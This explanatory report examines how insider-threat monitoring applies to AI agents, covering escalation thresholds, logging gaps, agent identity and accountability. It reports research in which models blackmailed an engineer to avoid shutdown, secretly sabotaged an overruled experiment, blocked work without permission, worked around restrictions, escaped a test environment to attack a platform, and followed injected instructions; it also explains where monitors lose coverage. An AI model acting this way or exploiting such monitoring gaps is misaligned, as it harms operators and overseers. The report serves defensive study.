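# Insider-threat monitoring for AI agents: do multi-signal escalation thresholds miss misuse of a single system?

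## Insider-threat monitoring and AI agents with internal access

Insider-threat monitoring tracks how people with legitimate access to an organisation's systems use that access, to find the few who misuse it. Unlike the intruders that most computer security guards against, insiders do not need to break in. A clerk who copies a client list before leaving for a competitor has a valid password and, on most days, a good reason to open the file. Any one odd action by someone with legitimate access probably has an innocent explanation, so monitoring programmes gather records from many systems, and many send a case to a human investigator only when several things look wrong at once.

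Organisations have begun to give AI agents the same kind of access. An AI agent with internal access is an AI model that acts through an organisation's own systems, using credentials the organisation has given it. Some agents work across a dozen systems, as an employee would, while others do nearly everything in one. Suppose a company's customer-support agent can read customer records, answer tickets (customers' numbered requests) and send email, and it begins to read records that no ticket calls for. It still answers tickets at its usual rate and its email looks the same, so only the customer database holds any trace of the change. The question is whether a monitoring rule that waits for several warning signs will miss such a case, and what a defender can change if it does.

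*Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by Trellix, a security vendor, in which 78% of 600 chief information security officers included AI agents and machine identities (accounts that belong to software) in their definition of insider risk. Microsoft calls the problem "agentic insiders", according to *Microsoft expands Project Perception to police AI agents* (Lagonsin, 2026). The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) revised its guide to insider threats in September 2026. The revised guide covers AI that outsiders use to deceive employees but not agents as insiders, according to *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (SecureWorld, 2026). CISA's advice on agents is in a separate document, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which six security agencies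 from five countries wrote together.

### Who counts as an insider

Standard definitions of insider threat refer to people. *Common Sense Guide* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021), a handbook from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, defines it as the potential for an individual with present or past authorised access to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that harms the organisation. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* uses the phrase "wittingly or unwittingly". Neither definition requires bad intent, which makes them easier to apply to software. In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, Martin and Mercer (2025) define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access, or intending to. They explicitly extend this definition to AI, arguing that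 it still works with "entity" in place of "person".

A monitoring team can observe access and how it is used, but not betrayal. For monitoring purposes, an insider is therefore any person or AI agent with legitimate access that could be used to cause harm. The term does not imply wrongdoing. The support agent was an insider on its first day, when it was reading only the records it needed.

Practitioners usually sort insider incidents by how the harm comes about. Morey Haber of the security company BeyondTrust, quoted in SecureWorld, divides them into malicious, negligent and compromised. *Deep Learning for Insider Threat Detection* (Yuan and Wu, 2020) uses nearly the same categories but calls the insiders traitors, unintentional perpetrators, and masqueraders, who act under a legitimate employee's identity. Each category has a rough counterpart among AI agents.

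| Human insider | AI agent | Why the support agent might read the extra records |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious: misuses access on purpose | Misaligned: pursues a goal its operators did not intend | Customer data serve some end other than answering tickets |
| Negligent: does harm through error or carelessness | Malfunctioning: carries out its task wrongly | It misreads an instruction and looks up everyone with the same surname |
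| Compromised: an outsider controls the person or the account | Manipulated: someone else steers it | A customer's message contains instructions that the agent follows |

The AI counterpart of the compromised employee is the easiest to document. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in material that an agent will read, and the agent treats the text as an instruction. The Australian Signals Directorate gives a scenario in which the manipulator is an insider. An employee without administrator rights asks a patching agent to install a security update and also to "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because it has write access to the whole file system. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a party with few privileges gets one with many to act for it. A thief who steals an agent's keys and logs in under its name is closer to Yuan and Wu's masquerader,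 since the agent itself does nothing unusual.

Misaligned and malfunctioning agents are harder to tell apart. In people, intent separates malice from negligence, and an investigator can look for it in messages, debts or a quarrel with a manager. An agent may overreach only because doing so completes the task. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report of an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. Its user had wanted the bookings but had not explicitly approved the method, and the agent could not undo the removal. The Directorate files the case under "goal misalignment and unintended behaviour", which combines the two classes, though an engineer might just as reasonably call it a malfunction.

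The extreme case is an agent whose goals are wrong from training onward, with no outside attacker involved. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reserves the term "agentic insider threat" for this case. It defines such an agent as one that passes its safety tests before release and diverges only in deployment. The survey concludes that no test before deployment can find the agent, so detection depends on monitoring. The first half of that conclusion follows from the definition and is not evidence of how common such agents are. The survey also expects monitoring to struggle with misbehaviour that lies dormant until triggered. It argues that logs show nothing odd beforehand and that the triggered response looks normal to anyone who does not know the trigger. That seems too strong as a general rule, because many harmful acts, such as opening a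 customer record that no ticket called for, leave a trace whatever triggered them.

All three causes in the table would produce the same entries in the database log. Rex Booth, security chief at the identity company SailPoint, says in SecureWorld that for insiders generally, malice, mistakes and compromised accounts are very hard to tell apart behind legitimate credentials. A detector can flag the activity without identifying the cause, but the people who respond need to know it, because a manipulated agent needs its inputs cleaned up and a misaligned one may need to be withdrawn altogether. The incident statistics don't separate the three causes either. In the Trellix survey that Pogorelec describes, companies attributed an average of 43% of their insider incidents to careless people, 29% to deliberate abuse and 28% to "AI or autonomous systems". The last category identifies the actor rather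 than the cause, so it could include any mixture of the three.

### From a log entry to an investigator

Suppose the support agent opens the record of a customer who has no open ticket. The customer database logs the time, the account, the record and the operation. The database log is one channel, meaning one monitored system or type of log. The ticket system and the mail server are two others.

A copy of the entry then goes to the security information and event management (SIEM) software, which gathers logs and applies detection rules to them. Gardner and colleagues describe a SIEM as drawing on databases, applications, networks and servers, and letting staff query sources that were previously separate. It can also take in non-computing records, such as badge records, so that a company can notice when someone logs in at a desk while the account's owner is not in the building.

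Detectors run inside the SIEM or beside it. A detector tests log entries against a fixed limit or against a baseline, a statistical record of what is normal for one account or a group of similar accounts. When something on the channel looks wrong, the detector emits a report called a signal. One stray read won't trigger a signal, but 400 reads in a day might if the account normally reads one record per ticket.

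The software then records the signal against the agent's account, perhaps as a number of risk points, and an escalation rule determines whether the accumulated signals warrant human review. A rule that normally needs several signals is a multi-signal threshold, and it comes in two forms. A count gate escalates only when a minimum number of different kinds of signal are present. A score threshold escalates when the total points pass a limit, so a single signal could be enough if the designers gave it enough weight.

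If the rule fires, the case goes to an analyst in the security operations centre (SOC), the team that reviews and investigates alerts. MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, calls the SOC the "operational focal point for incident detection, analysis, and response" in its manual *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022). The analyst looks up the reads, checks for tickets that might explain them, and asks the agent's owner what changed.

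An alert is a notice generated by software, and it may sit unopened in a queue or on a dashboard. An escalation passes a case from automatic scoring to a human investigator. Many security operations centers also use "escalation" for a later step, when a junior analyst hands a case to a senior one. The support agent's reads could trigger an alert every day for a month without ever causing an escalation. The company's software would then have detected and recorded the misuse without anyone knowing about it.

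The case for combining signals comes from incidents involving human insiders. Gardner and colleagues describe an employee who disabled her organisation's antivirus software, installed malware, used it to get into her supervisor's system and planted a logic bomb (code that does damage when a set condition is met) on a critical server. They say proper auditing would have raised separate alerts for the antivirus software, the malware's network traffic and the changes to the server. The organisation didn't think any of these events alone deserved a closer look. They argue that correlating the events would have produced a high-priority alert. This is a good argument for correlation, but it depends on the insider having left traces in three places.

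### Recall, precision and the base rate

An escalation rule's recall is the share of real misuse that it catches. Its precision is the share of alerts reaching an investigator that are real misuse. The base rate is the share of monitored accounts that were actually misused in a given period.

A hypothetical example shows how base rate, recall and precision interact. A company monitors 2,010 accounts, and in one month ten of them are involved in misuse, a base rate of about 0.5%. Its detector flags eight of the ten, so recall is 80%. It also flags one in twenty of the 2,000 innocent accounts, which adds 100 false alarms. Investigators therefore receive 108 cases, of which eight are real, so precision is about 7%. Precision is low even with a decent detector because innocent accounts outnumber the others by 200 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false alarms than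 real cases.

Suppose the company now requires a second signal, from a detector on another channel with the same error rate. If the two detectors err independently, which real ones seldom quite do, only five innocent accounts will set off both. If six of the ten misused accounts also set off both, recall falls from 80% to 60%, but precision rises from 7% to 55% and investigators have 11 cases instead of 108, a trade most managers would accept.

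### Where the field's knowledge comes from

Much of what the field knows about insiders comes from the CERT Division of the Software Engineering Institute, which has studied them since 2001, beginning with work for the US Secret Service. Its repository holds more than 3,000 incidents. According to Gardner and colleagues, an incident is included only if the perpetrator was charged and convicted or a court found them liable. This makes the cases dependable but leaves out insiders who were never caught. Researchers can therefore use the repository to study what caught insiders did beforehand, but not to calculate the recall of any monitoring rule, because nobody knows how many cases are missing.

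Real activity logs are scarcer still, since companies rarely publish their employees' email. Yuan and Wu found no comprehensive real-world data set open to researchers. Most of the recent studies they reviewed used synthetic data from CERT, which simulate the logs of a whole company, including a few malicious insiders (five among several thousand employees in one widely used version). Government programmes supplied a third source. The largest US effort, Anomaly Detection at Multiple Scales (ADAMS), was a $35 million project that the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran from 2011 to 2014 to detect insider threats in very large data sets. All of this work studied people, real or simulated.

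### Misuse on a single channel

People leave traces in many kinds of records. Gardner and colleagues recommend forty data sources for insider analysis, including fifteen non-technical ones such as disciplinary records, travel reports, performance evaluations and company credit card records. The support agent has no badge, travel or resignation records. It appears in only a handful of the forty sources, and its misuse may appear in only one.

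Single-channel misuse is misuse of access that leaves traces on only one channel. Whether a case qualifies depends on what the defender logs as well as on what the agent does. If the company does not log outgoing email, an agent that reads records and then mails them out will also look like a single-channel case. The support agent's reads remain a single-channel case even if the company compares the database log with the ticket queue. The comparison shows that the reads were unnecessary, but the ticket system looks normal on its own, so the result is still one signal about one channel.

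Single-channel misuse can involve many events. The support agent might read 9,000 records over a week, producing 9,000 log entries on the same channel. Conversely, a single event, such as sending an email with a confidential attachment, can leave entries in the mail log, the file-access log and the log of a data-loss-prevention tool (software that checks for sensitive material leaving the network).

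Misuse of a single system also differs from slow misuse, which spreads over months in amounts too small to stand out on any given day. An insider can misuse several systems slowly or one system quickly. Analyzing activity over a longer period helps detect slow misuse, but it may not help when a rule requires a second kind of signal, because the support agent might not produce one even in a year.

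The invented count above assumed that misuse usually shows on both channels, and requiring the second signal made the company miss a quarter of the cases it had been catching. If all ten misused accounts instead belong to agents like the support agent, the first detector still flags eight. Their misuse doesn't show on the second channel, so the second detector flags each of those eight only as often as it flags an innocent account, one time in twenty. An investigator would then receive an expected 0.4 real cases a month, along with five false alarms.

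## Recording what an agent does and who answers for it

When a monitoring team investigates a clerk for copying a client list, it can normally assume that the clerk's account belongs to one person, whom a manager can ask for an explanation. That person also knew that misuse could lead to dismissal or prosecution, which presumably deters some people. But the log may record an AI agent's actions under someone else's name, the agent's explanation may be of little use, and the threat of dismissal does not deter it.

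The OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains standards for logging in to online services, answered questions about agents from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026). The response points out that anomaly detection, rate limits and audit logs all depend on the first of these links, because they assume that a credential maps to a single actor with consistent habits. When an agent logs in as an employee, this assumption fails for both of them. The employee's record then includes the agent's work, which makes a hijacked account harder to detect.

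### Whose name is in the log

The quickest way to set up the support agent is to let it log in as an employee. Suppose it uses the account of Dana, who leads the support team. The database log then shows her name for every record the agent opens. When the agent starts opening the records of customers without tickets, an investigator sees 400 records opened under Dana's name in a day and asks her about it. She may have no idea what happened. Or she may have opened fifty of them herself for a friend at a competitor, and she can blame the agent because the log doesn't distinguish her activity from the agent's.

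Security engineers call the missing property non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did something so that they can't deny it. NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* describes handing one's credentials to an agent as a common pattern, and warns that agents running under a person's local computer account also undermine non-repudiation. Members of the OpenID Foundation's group report that private equity firms have let AI assistants use partners' credentials to access email and document stores for acquisition research, and that insurers have agents deciding claims while logged in as human adjusters. These practitioners' anecdotes show that the practice has reached sensitive work, but not how common it is.

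Borrowed credentials also make some older detectors unreliable. A rule that compares logins with badge records would fire whenever the agent logged in as Dana while she was at home. A team tired of these false alarms would probably switch the rule off for her account, and it would then miss a thief who had her password.

If the support agent uses a service account, which belongs to software rather than to a person, the log at least doesn't name Dana. But suppose the company created the account years ago for a script that copies tickets overnight, and two other programs now share it. Once the agent uses it too, the database log shows that software read the records but not which software. Investigators have nobody obvious to question, and the administrator who issued the account may know only that it works. Bradshaw (2026), in *An AI Agent Is Not a Service Account*, imagines a purchasing agent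 in this position. After two weeks, an audit flags orders beyond the agent's authority, and the agent has also changed suppliers' bank details. It has no named sponsor, and the evidence is a jumble of chat traces, prompt fragments and tool logs.

Programs often log in to such accounts with an API key, a long string used in place of a password. As NIST notes, a static key doesn't prove identity, because anyone who holds it can use it. The company therefore can't even be sure that one of its four programs read the records.

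Official guidance favours giving each agent its own identity, tied to whoever operates it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend that each agent have its own cryptographic keys or certificates. They also recommend that organisations keep a registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and refuse any agent or key that isn't on it. The agent now appears in the log as "support-agent-01", and if the company lists an owner for each agent in the registry, this one's may well be Dana again. The investigator still goes to see her, but as the person who knows what the agent is for and what changed last week.

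The OpenID Foundation lists what a system should record about each grant of access to an agent. For a support agent at work on one ticket, the entries might look like this:

| What to record | Entry for the support agent |
|---|---|
| Who issued the access | The company's identity server |
| Which agent received it | support-agent-01 |
| Whom the agent is acting for | Dana, who assigned ticket 5127 |
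| What the access covers, and where | Reading one customer's record in the customer database |
| When it is valid | 14:02 to 14:07 |
| How delegation narrowed it | From all customers to one |
| What the database decided | Allowed |

Access this narrow would also have prevented much of the trouble. The system would refuse an attempt to open another customer's record, and a run of refusals is much better evidence of misuse than an unusual number of permitted requests, though it is still a signal on only one channel. Controls can be far looser in practice. The foundation's members have seen production systems that store access tokens valid for four months.

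Even with its own identity, an agent is less stable than an employee. Two agents that run on the same model can behave quite differently if their standing instructions differ, and according to the OpenID Foundation, existing identity systems have no way to represent this. It is also unsettled whether an agent keeps its identity after an update. An investigator who finds support-agent-01 in the logs for March and April may in effect be looking at two different agents, and can't tell unless the company also recorded the model version and the instructions.

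NIST began its own work on the subject in February with a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) set no requirements but asked how agents could log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way, and how to tie those actions back to a human's authorisation. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In September NIST (2026) finalised guidance on protecting access tokens from misuse, and in October it published a second post on agents, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). NIST plans to publish a practice guide with example implementations as the project's final product.

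### How missing records hide a second channel

Suppose the support agent reads the extra records, saves them to a file on a shared drive and emails the file to an outside address, so its misuse touches three channels. Each channel has a detector that catches 80% of such misuse, and the company escalates when at least two of the three fire. If the detectors err independently, this rule catches about 90% of cases. If the company keeps no mail log, both remaining detectors have to fire, and the figure drops to 64%. If it keeps no file log either, only one detector is left, and the rule catches nothing unless a false alarm on an unrelated channel supplies the second signal.

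A multi-signal threshold can miss misuse even when every log is switched on. Suppose the agent reads the database through the shared service account, saves the file under its own name and sends the email as Dana. A SIEM that counts signals by account finds one signal on each of three accounts and escalates none of them. The records all exist, but no common identifier links them. Sharing an account can produce the opposite error. If the ticket script and the agent each behave unusually once, their shared account shows two signals, even though neither program misused anything.

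Agents create such gaps more readily than employees do. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can start sub-agents and pass tasks along in ways that operators don't always see. The tools agents call may also work outside the area that the organisation monitors. According to the OpenID Foundation, after several handovers the last system in the chain may be able to identify only the last agent, not the person who made the original request. The foundation also found that software for inspecting ordinary web requests can miss agent traffic that moves to a streaming connection.

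A test at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found gaps of this kind in a working monitoring system. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in March that its staff member David Rein had spent three weeks probing Anthropic's internal agent monitoring with the company's cooperation. METR added in May that a bug had left calls by subagents unmonitored, and that the monitors were much less likely to cover traffic that did not register as coming from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The subagent bug was fixed within 24 hours of its discovery. METR describes the other gap as it stood during the exercise and does not report a fix. Rein suspected that more basic flaws remained.

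These findings are from early 2026 and concern a system in which AI models check the work of other agents, which is quite different from an ordinary SIEM. Rein was also looking for gaps in the monitoring, not measuring how much activity they let through, and METR says that none of them severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report on the model then in use. The finding is still relevant to other companies because the monitoring missed a whole class of activity while it was running. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent assessors inside AI companies check whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, as well as whether they flag harmful behaviour. Coverage needs its own check because a detector's recall is measured only on the logs it receives.

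A company can roughly check its records of an agent's activity by comparing them with the logs of the systems the agent uses. If the customer database logged 400 reads under the support agent's identity but the agent's session records contain only 250, the other 150 came from a subagent, an unrecorded tool or someone else with the agent's key.

The records also have to be protected from the agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise running agents in isolated areas where they cannot write to logs. This would have prevented the patching agent in their scenario from deleting the firewall logs.

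### Asking an agent why

After reading the logs of an employee's activity, an investigator's next step is to talk to the employee. An investigator can question an agent too, but its answer is new text that may have little to do with what produced the logged reads. A support agent that starts each ticket afresh has no memory of earlier ones, and language models tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible answers. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that some AI systems have shown they can hide their intentions. Sometimes investigators can't question the agent at all. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how OpenAI's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Charnock and colleagues, the investigators could not query the model involved.

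There is, however, a good argument that agents are easier to hold to account than people. Everything an agent reads and does passes through software, so a company can keep its instructions, the documents it opened, each tool call and its result, and often its written reasoning. No employer has a comparable record of an employee's working day, or of a rival's phone call before a theft. A complete session record would also link the database reads, the saved file and the email, even if the agent used three accounts. If one customer's message looks like a planted instruction, an investigator can rerun the session without it and see whether the extra reads stop, which nobody can do with an employee.

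The difficulties are mostly practical. The same prompt can lead an agent to different actions, so a single rerun proves little. A rerun also requires the same model version, which the developer may have withdrawn. Full logs are very large, and the Australian Signals Directorate describes much of their content as repetitive, loosely structured or of no use for oversight. They also duplicate any customer data the agent read, and the company then has to protect that copy too. At OpenAI, the incident was so large that investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

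Even so, the argument seems right about reconstructing events. Rein expected investigation after the fact to catch most attacks by Anthropic's agents, though probably not all, as long as nothing had interfered with the monitoring first. The argument is weaker on why an agent acted, since a written chain of reasoning may leave out what drove the action.

### Who answers for it

Even with a perfect transcript of the support agent's week, the company would still have to decide who is responsible. It could be the agent's owner, the company that deployed it, the developer that built the model, or the user whose request the agent was carrying out. The answer depends largely on the cause. If an employee asked the agent to collect the records, that employee is the obvious person to answer for it. If the owner wrote an ambiguous instruction and the agent took it too broadly, the fault is closer to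 the owner. If the model had bad goals from training onward, the developer seems responsible, but the deploying company still chose to give it access to every customer.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a voluntary document published in October 2026 by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies or controls. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. The support agent's reads could meet this definition if the agent were misaligned, but not if a customer's message had steered it. To show that nobody instructed the agent, the company must have kept all the text that reached it, so evidence retention is one of the document's ten practices. The agencies wrote the practices mainly for organisations that train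 or evaluate very capable agents, but say they may also apply to deployers.

Making a person approve each action may not settle who is responsible. NIST and the OpenID Foundation both warn that people who face constant requests begin to click "allow" by reflex. The approver's name would then appear beside hundreds of decisions that person never really made. The foundation prefers limits that people set in advance and the access system enforces. It also raises a harder case, in which an agent serves a chat channel of twelve people with different permissions. Existing frameworks cannot express whose permissions should apply, and if the agent opens a file that only three of the twelve may see, it is unclear who requested it.

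The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership for agents in their policies. An internal policy can name someone with the authority to switch off support-agent-01, so that an investigator who finds the agent in the log knows whom to call. A court would still decide for itself how to divide the blame between deployer and developer.

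### What replaces deterrence

An agent has no job to lose, so the threat of dismissal cannot deter it as it might an employee. According to the Australian Signals Directorate, agents may behave differently during evaluations. This can look like deterrence, but an operator who sees good behaviour only during tests learns little about how the agent behaves at other times. Sanctions still work on the people around the agent. An employee who knows that the log records the source of every request has a reason not to ask a patching agent to delete the firewall logs.

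For the agent itself, the nearest substitute is to take away its access. The OpenID Foundation wants organisations to be able to revoke an agent's identity immediately without affecting the human account behind it or other agents. This is another drawback of letting an agent share an account. If the support agent logs in as Dana, revoking its credentials locks her out too, and if it uses the shared service account, revoking them also stops the overnight ticket script. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend automatic rules that restrict an agent's permissions when it does something unexpected.

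Rollback can mean returning the agent to an earlier version that behaved well, or undoing what it did. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) advised organisations to have ways to reverse an agent's actions where necessary, and to interrupt or halt it in the middle of a task. Some actions can't be undone. The assistant in the agency's gym case could not restore the other customer's place, although a person at the gym might have been able to. Disclosure is harder to reverse than deletion, because a company can restore a deleted record from a backup but can't recall one that has reached an outsider.

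Retraining is usually up to the developer, but a company that deploys an agent can rewrite its instructions, narrow its permissions or switch it to another model. Unlike dismissing one clerk, correcting a model can change every agent that runs on it. A fault in the model can also affect all of those agents, so the owner of one that misbehaves should warn the owners of the others. NIST, NSA and CISA advise verifying and strengthening an agent's containment before letting it resume work.

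All of these remedies begin only after somebody notices the problem. Revoking access can only stop an agent partway through its misuse, whereas the prospect of dismissal can deter an employee from starting. The support agent reads 9,000 records a week, so it reads nearly 1,300 more each day that its case waits for a second signal.

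## Choosing warning signs without a human motive

Before a company can combine signals, it has to decide what its detectors should look for. For employees, some of the most trusted warning signs come from outside the computer logs, such as a resignation, a bad performance review or a feud with a manager, because they suggest a reason to misuse access. The support agent will never resign or resent a review, so its owners need other signs. To choose them, they need some idea of why agents misuse access.

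### The path from grievance to harm

The best-known account of human insiders is the critical path, which Shaw and Sellers described in the CIA's journal in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (2015). An employee arrives with predispositions, such as a drinking problem, a record of breaking rules or ties to a rival organisation. Stressors follow, such as a demotion, a debt or a death in the family. The employee then worries colleagues by picking fights, breaking security rules or hiding foreign travel. Finally, the organisation responds badly, by ignoring the problem or making it worse. Shaw and Sellers describe a chief information officer who hacked his former employer several years after it dismissed him. He said security staff had provoked him by humiliating him.

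Shaw and Sellers say that risk grows as these factors accumulate, in roughly this order. They suggest that analysts could give each factor points and compare an employee's total with those of known cases. The total would be a risk score like a SIEM's, with most of the points coming from the person's life.

The CERT Division built narrower models from its own cases. In its model of sabotage, an employee's expectations grow under lax management until something frustrates them, such as a new supervisor who enforces the rules on computer use. The employee becomes disgruntled, gets into conflicts at work, and then makes technical preparations for an attack. In the 30 cases behind the model, every saboteur had unmet expectations, and 97% had come to the attention of supervisors or colleagues before they attacked.

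People who stole intellectual property showed different warning signs from saboteurs. CERT found signs of job dissatisfaction in only 23% of 48 such cases, so a detector for anger would find many saboteurs but miss most of these thieves. Some of the thieves worked mostly alone and felt they owned what they had helped to create, while others followed or led a group with a plan. Timing was a better clue than dissatisfaction, since about 56% stole within a month of leaving and 65% had already accepted another job or started a competing company.

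These percentages describe only insiders whom investigators caught, and they mean little without the matching figures for honest employees. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before they gave secrets to a foreign government. If 30% of ordinary employees had such an experience over the same period, knowing about it would roughly triple the odds that an employee is an insider. If one employee in 1,000 were an insider, about three in 1,000 of those with a bad experience would be.

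Shaw and Sellers acknowledge that only a small minority of people with the predispositions go on to act, and that nobody has firmly established that the method can predict who will. Developers of a scoring tool based on the path later ran a pilot comparison, in which mean scores were 14.8 for employees in good standing, 27.0 for people under referral for investigation and 51.7 for known offenders. The gaps are large, but an investigation also adds to an offender's file the kind of history that raises the score.

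Hindsight affects individual cases too. Shaw and Sellers list warning signs for Ana Montes, a US defence analyst who spied for Cuba. One is that she reportedly left an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. Later work on the same model cites her as an insider who kept quiet enough to escape notice.

### Motive as a software setting

Microsoft Purview Insider Risk Management, a monitoring product, turns parts of this theory into settings. A customer chooses a policy, which is a set of scoring rules that starts to apply to someone after a triggering event. Microsoft supplies policy templates with different triggers, and three of these templates show how the product treats people and agents differently.

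| Template | Events that start the scoring |
|---|---|
| Data theft by departing users | A resignation or termination date from the human resources (HR) system, or deletion of the person's account |
| Data leaks by risky users | A poor review, a performance improvement notice or a change of job level; threatening, harassing or discriminatory messages |
| Risky Agents | Risky prompts; sensitive responses; access to sensitive or priority files; visits to risky websites; sharing files outside the organisation; more activity than the agent's usual for the day |

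Microsoft explains that the policy does not evaluate a person as a potential risk until a trigger occurs, although an administrator can add someone by hand. Under the first template, a clerk who has not resigned gets no score for copying the client list, whatever its size. For employees, this restraint has some merit because it spares most of them from scrutiny and limits false alarms. It is also optional, since the general template for data leaks can start from a serious data-loss-prevention alert, regardless of the person's circumstances.

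The support agent has no HR file, so the employment triggers in the first two rows can never fire for it. Every trigger in the Risky Agents template concerns something the agent received or did. According to Microsoft's *Insider risk management for risky agents*, Microsoft applies this template by default, and alerts appear when an agent's activity exceeds the policy's thresholds. Microsoft still labelled the template a preview in May 2026. It planned a general release to customers with certain subscriptions between mid-June and the end of July 2026, according to itelio's *(Updated) Microsoft Purview for agents*, a repost of a Microsoft notice.

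Dropping the motive requirement removes one obstacle to catching agents, but the template's coverage is still narrow. It applies to agents on Copilot Studio and Foundry, two Microsoft services for building them, and its file triggers refer to SharePoint, Microsoft's document store. The support agent works in a customer database, so its extra reads would set off a trigger only if the prompts looked risky, its responses contained sensitive material, or its activity that day rose above its baseline.

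### Why agents misuse access

Much of the evidence on agents' reasons comes from staged experiments. In 2025 Anthropic published tests of "agentic misalignment", in which a model working as an agent takes harmful actions that its operators did not ask for. The tests put models from several developers in fictional dilemmas, each with a goal, tools and an unethical way to achieve the goal. In the most discussed scenario, the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96% of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* (2026). Other scenarios gave models the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

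Anthropic's researchers attribute the blackmail that followed a threatened shutdown to a gap in training rather than a grievance, although an insider-threat analyst would see a stressor followed by a hostile act. In *Teaching Claude Why*, a longer account of the same work, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report that nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats in which the model used no tools. They think that when the model faced an unfamiliar situation as an agent, it treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and behaved as AIs in such stories do. In one test of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. If the researchers are right, a monitor would have no build-up of resentment to detect, because the wrong kind of situation is enough to cause the misbehavior.

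Training has since improved results on the blackmail test, and Anthropic reports that every Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has a perfect score. A good score can still mislead a monitoring team that uses such scores to measure an agent's predisposition and gives extra risk points to agents whose model scored poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on similar scenarios, yet it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that such training makes misalignment harder to detect while removing little of it.

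The researchers also found that the content of the training mattered more than its resemblance to the test. About 10,000 examples of a model resisting temptations similar to those in the tests reduced Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to only 15%. When the examples also discussed the model's values, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which the model advised users on their own ethical problems, worked equally well.

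Even an accurate score would be of limited use to an investigator, because every agent on the same model shares it. If a company has 50 agents on one model and gives each of them five extra points, that has the same effect as lowering their limit by five, and the company still can't tell which of the 50 to look at.

Newer models from other developers have also misbehaved in staged tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) searched for failures in models from six developers. In one simulation, a research agent at an AI lab had objected to an experiment, and the project lead had overruled it and restricted its right to post messages. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly interfered with the experiment in 11 of 20 runs. Of the 11 other models, one did so once and the rest never, although many blocked or changed the work without permission and told the team. The researchers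 had adjusted the scenario against particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the counts cannot be used to rank the models or predict how often this would happen in real use.

This scenario looks much more like the critical path, with a complaint, a heavy-handed response and then sabotage. But the complaint and the response were scripted in every run, so the counts can't show whether the restriction provoked anything. An earlier objection is still worth logging because it is a good reason to check the work if the agent later reports that everything went well. It would be a mistake to treat the objection as misconduct, since companies should want agents to object openly.

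Outside staged dilemmas, agents often break rules simply to finish a task. OpenAI staff who used GPT-5.4 to monitor the company's internal coding agents described the main problem as an obsession with completing the task, or appearing to complete it. The agents worked around restrictions to do what a user had asked, especially when the user's wording had accidentally encouraged it. At that point, the staff had seen no evidence of motives beyond the task, such as self-preservation.

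The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 seems to fit this pattern. The OpenAI agents involved were taking a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that hundreds of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

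Anthropic reached a similar view of its own cybersecurity incidents. It concluded that its models' actions were misaligned, but that the models pursued no goals beyond their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop the task, and did not hide evidence. In a follow-up test, Anthropic altered a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to conduct a cyberattack.

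Two of these accounts come from developers describing their own models, and none of the accounts would include an agent that successfully hid a private goal. They still suggest looking first for agents that ignore the limits on their assigned work. Unlike a clerk who steals a client list, many of these agents were pursuing what they had been asked to do, so a monitor that checks only for disloyalty could miss them.

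### What could take the place of motive

*Misaligned AI as a new insider risk*, by the safety lab Apollo Research, calls the potential risk from AI models "functionally indistinguishable" from the risk from people, and criticizes insider-risk policies for not yet adapting. That may well be true of the harm, since a customer's privacy suffers equally whoever opens the record, but not of the warning signs. Martin and Mercer's commentary for RUSI says that practitioners struggle to find valid signs even in people, and that knowing what to look for in AI is harder still.

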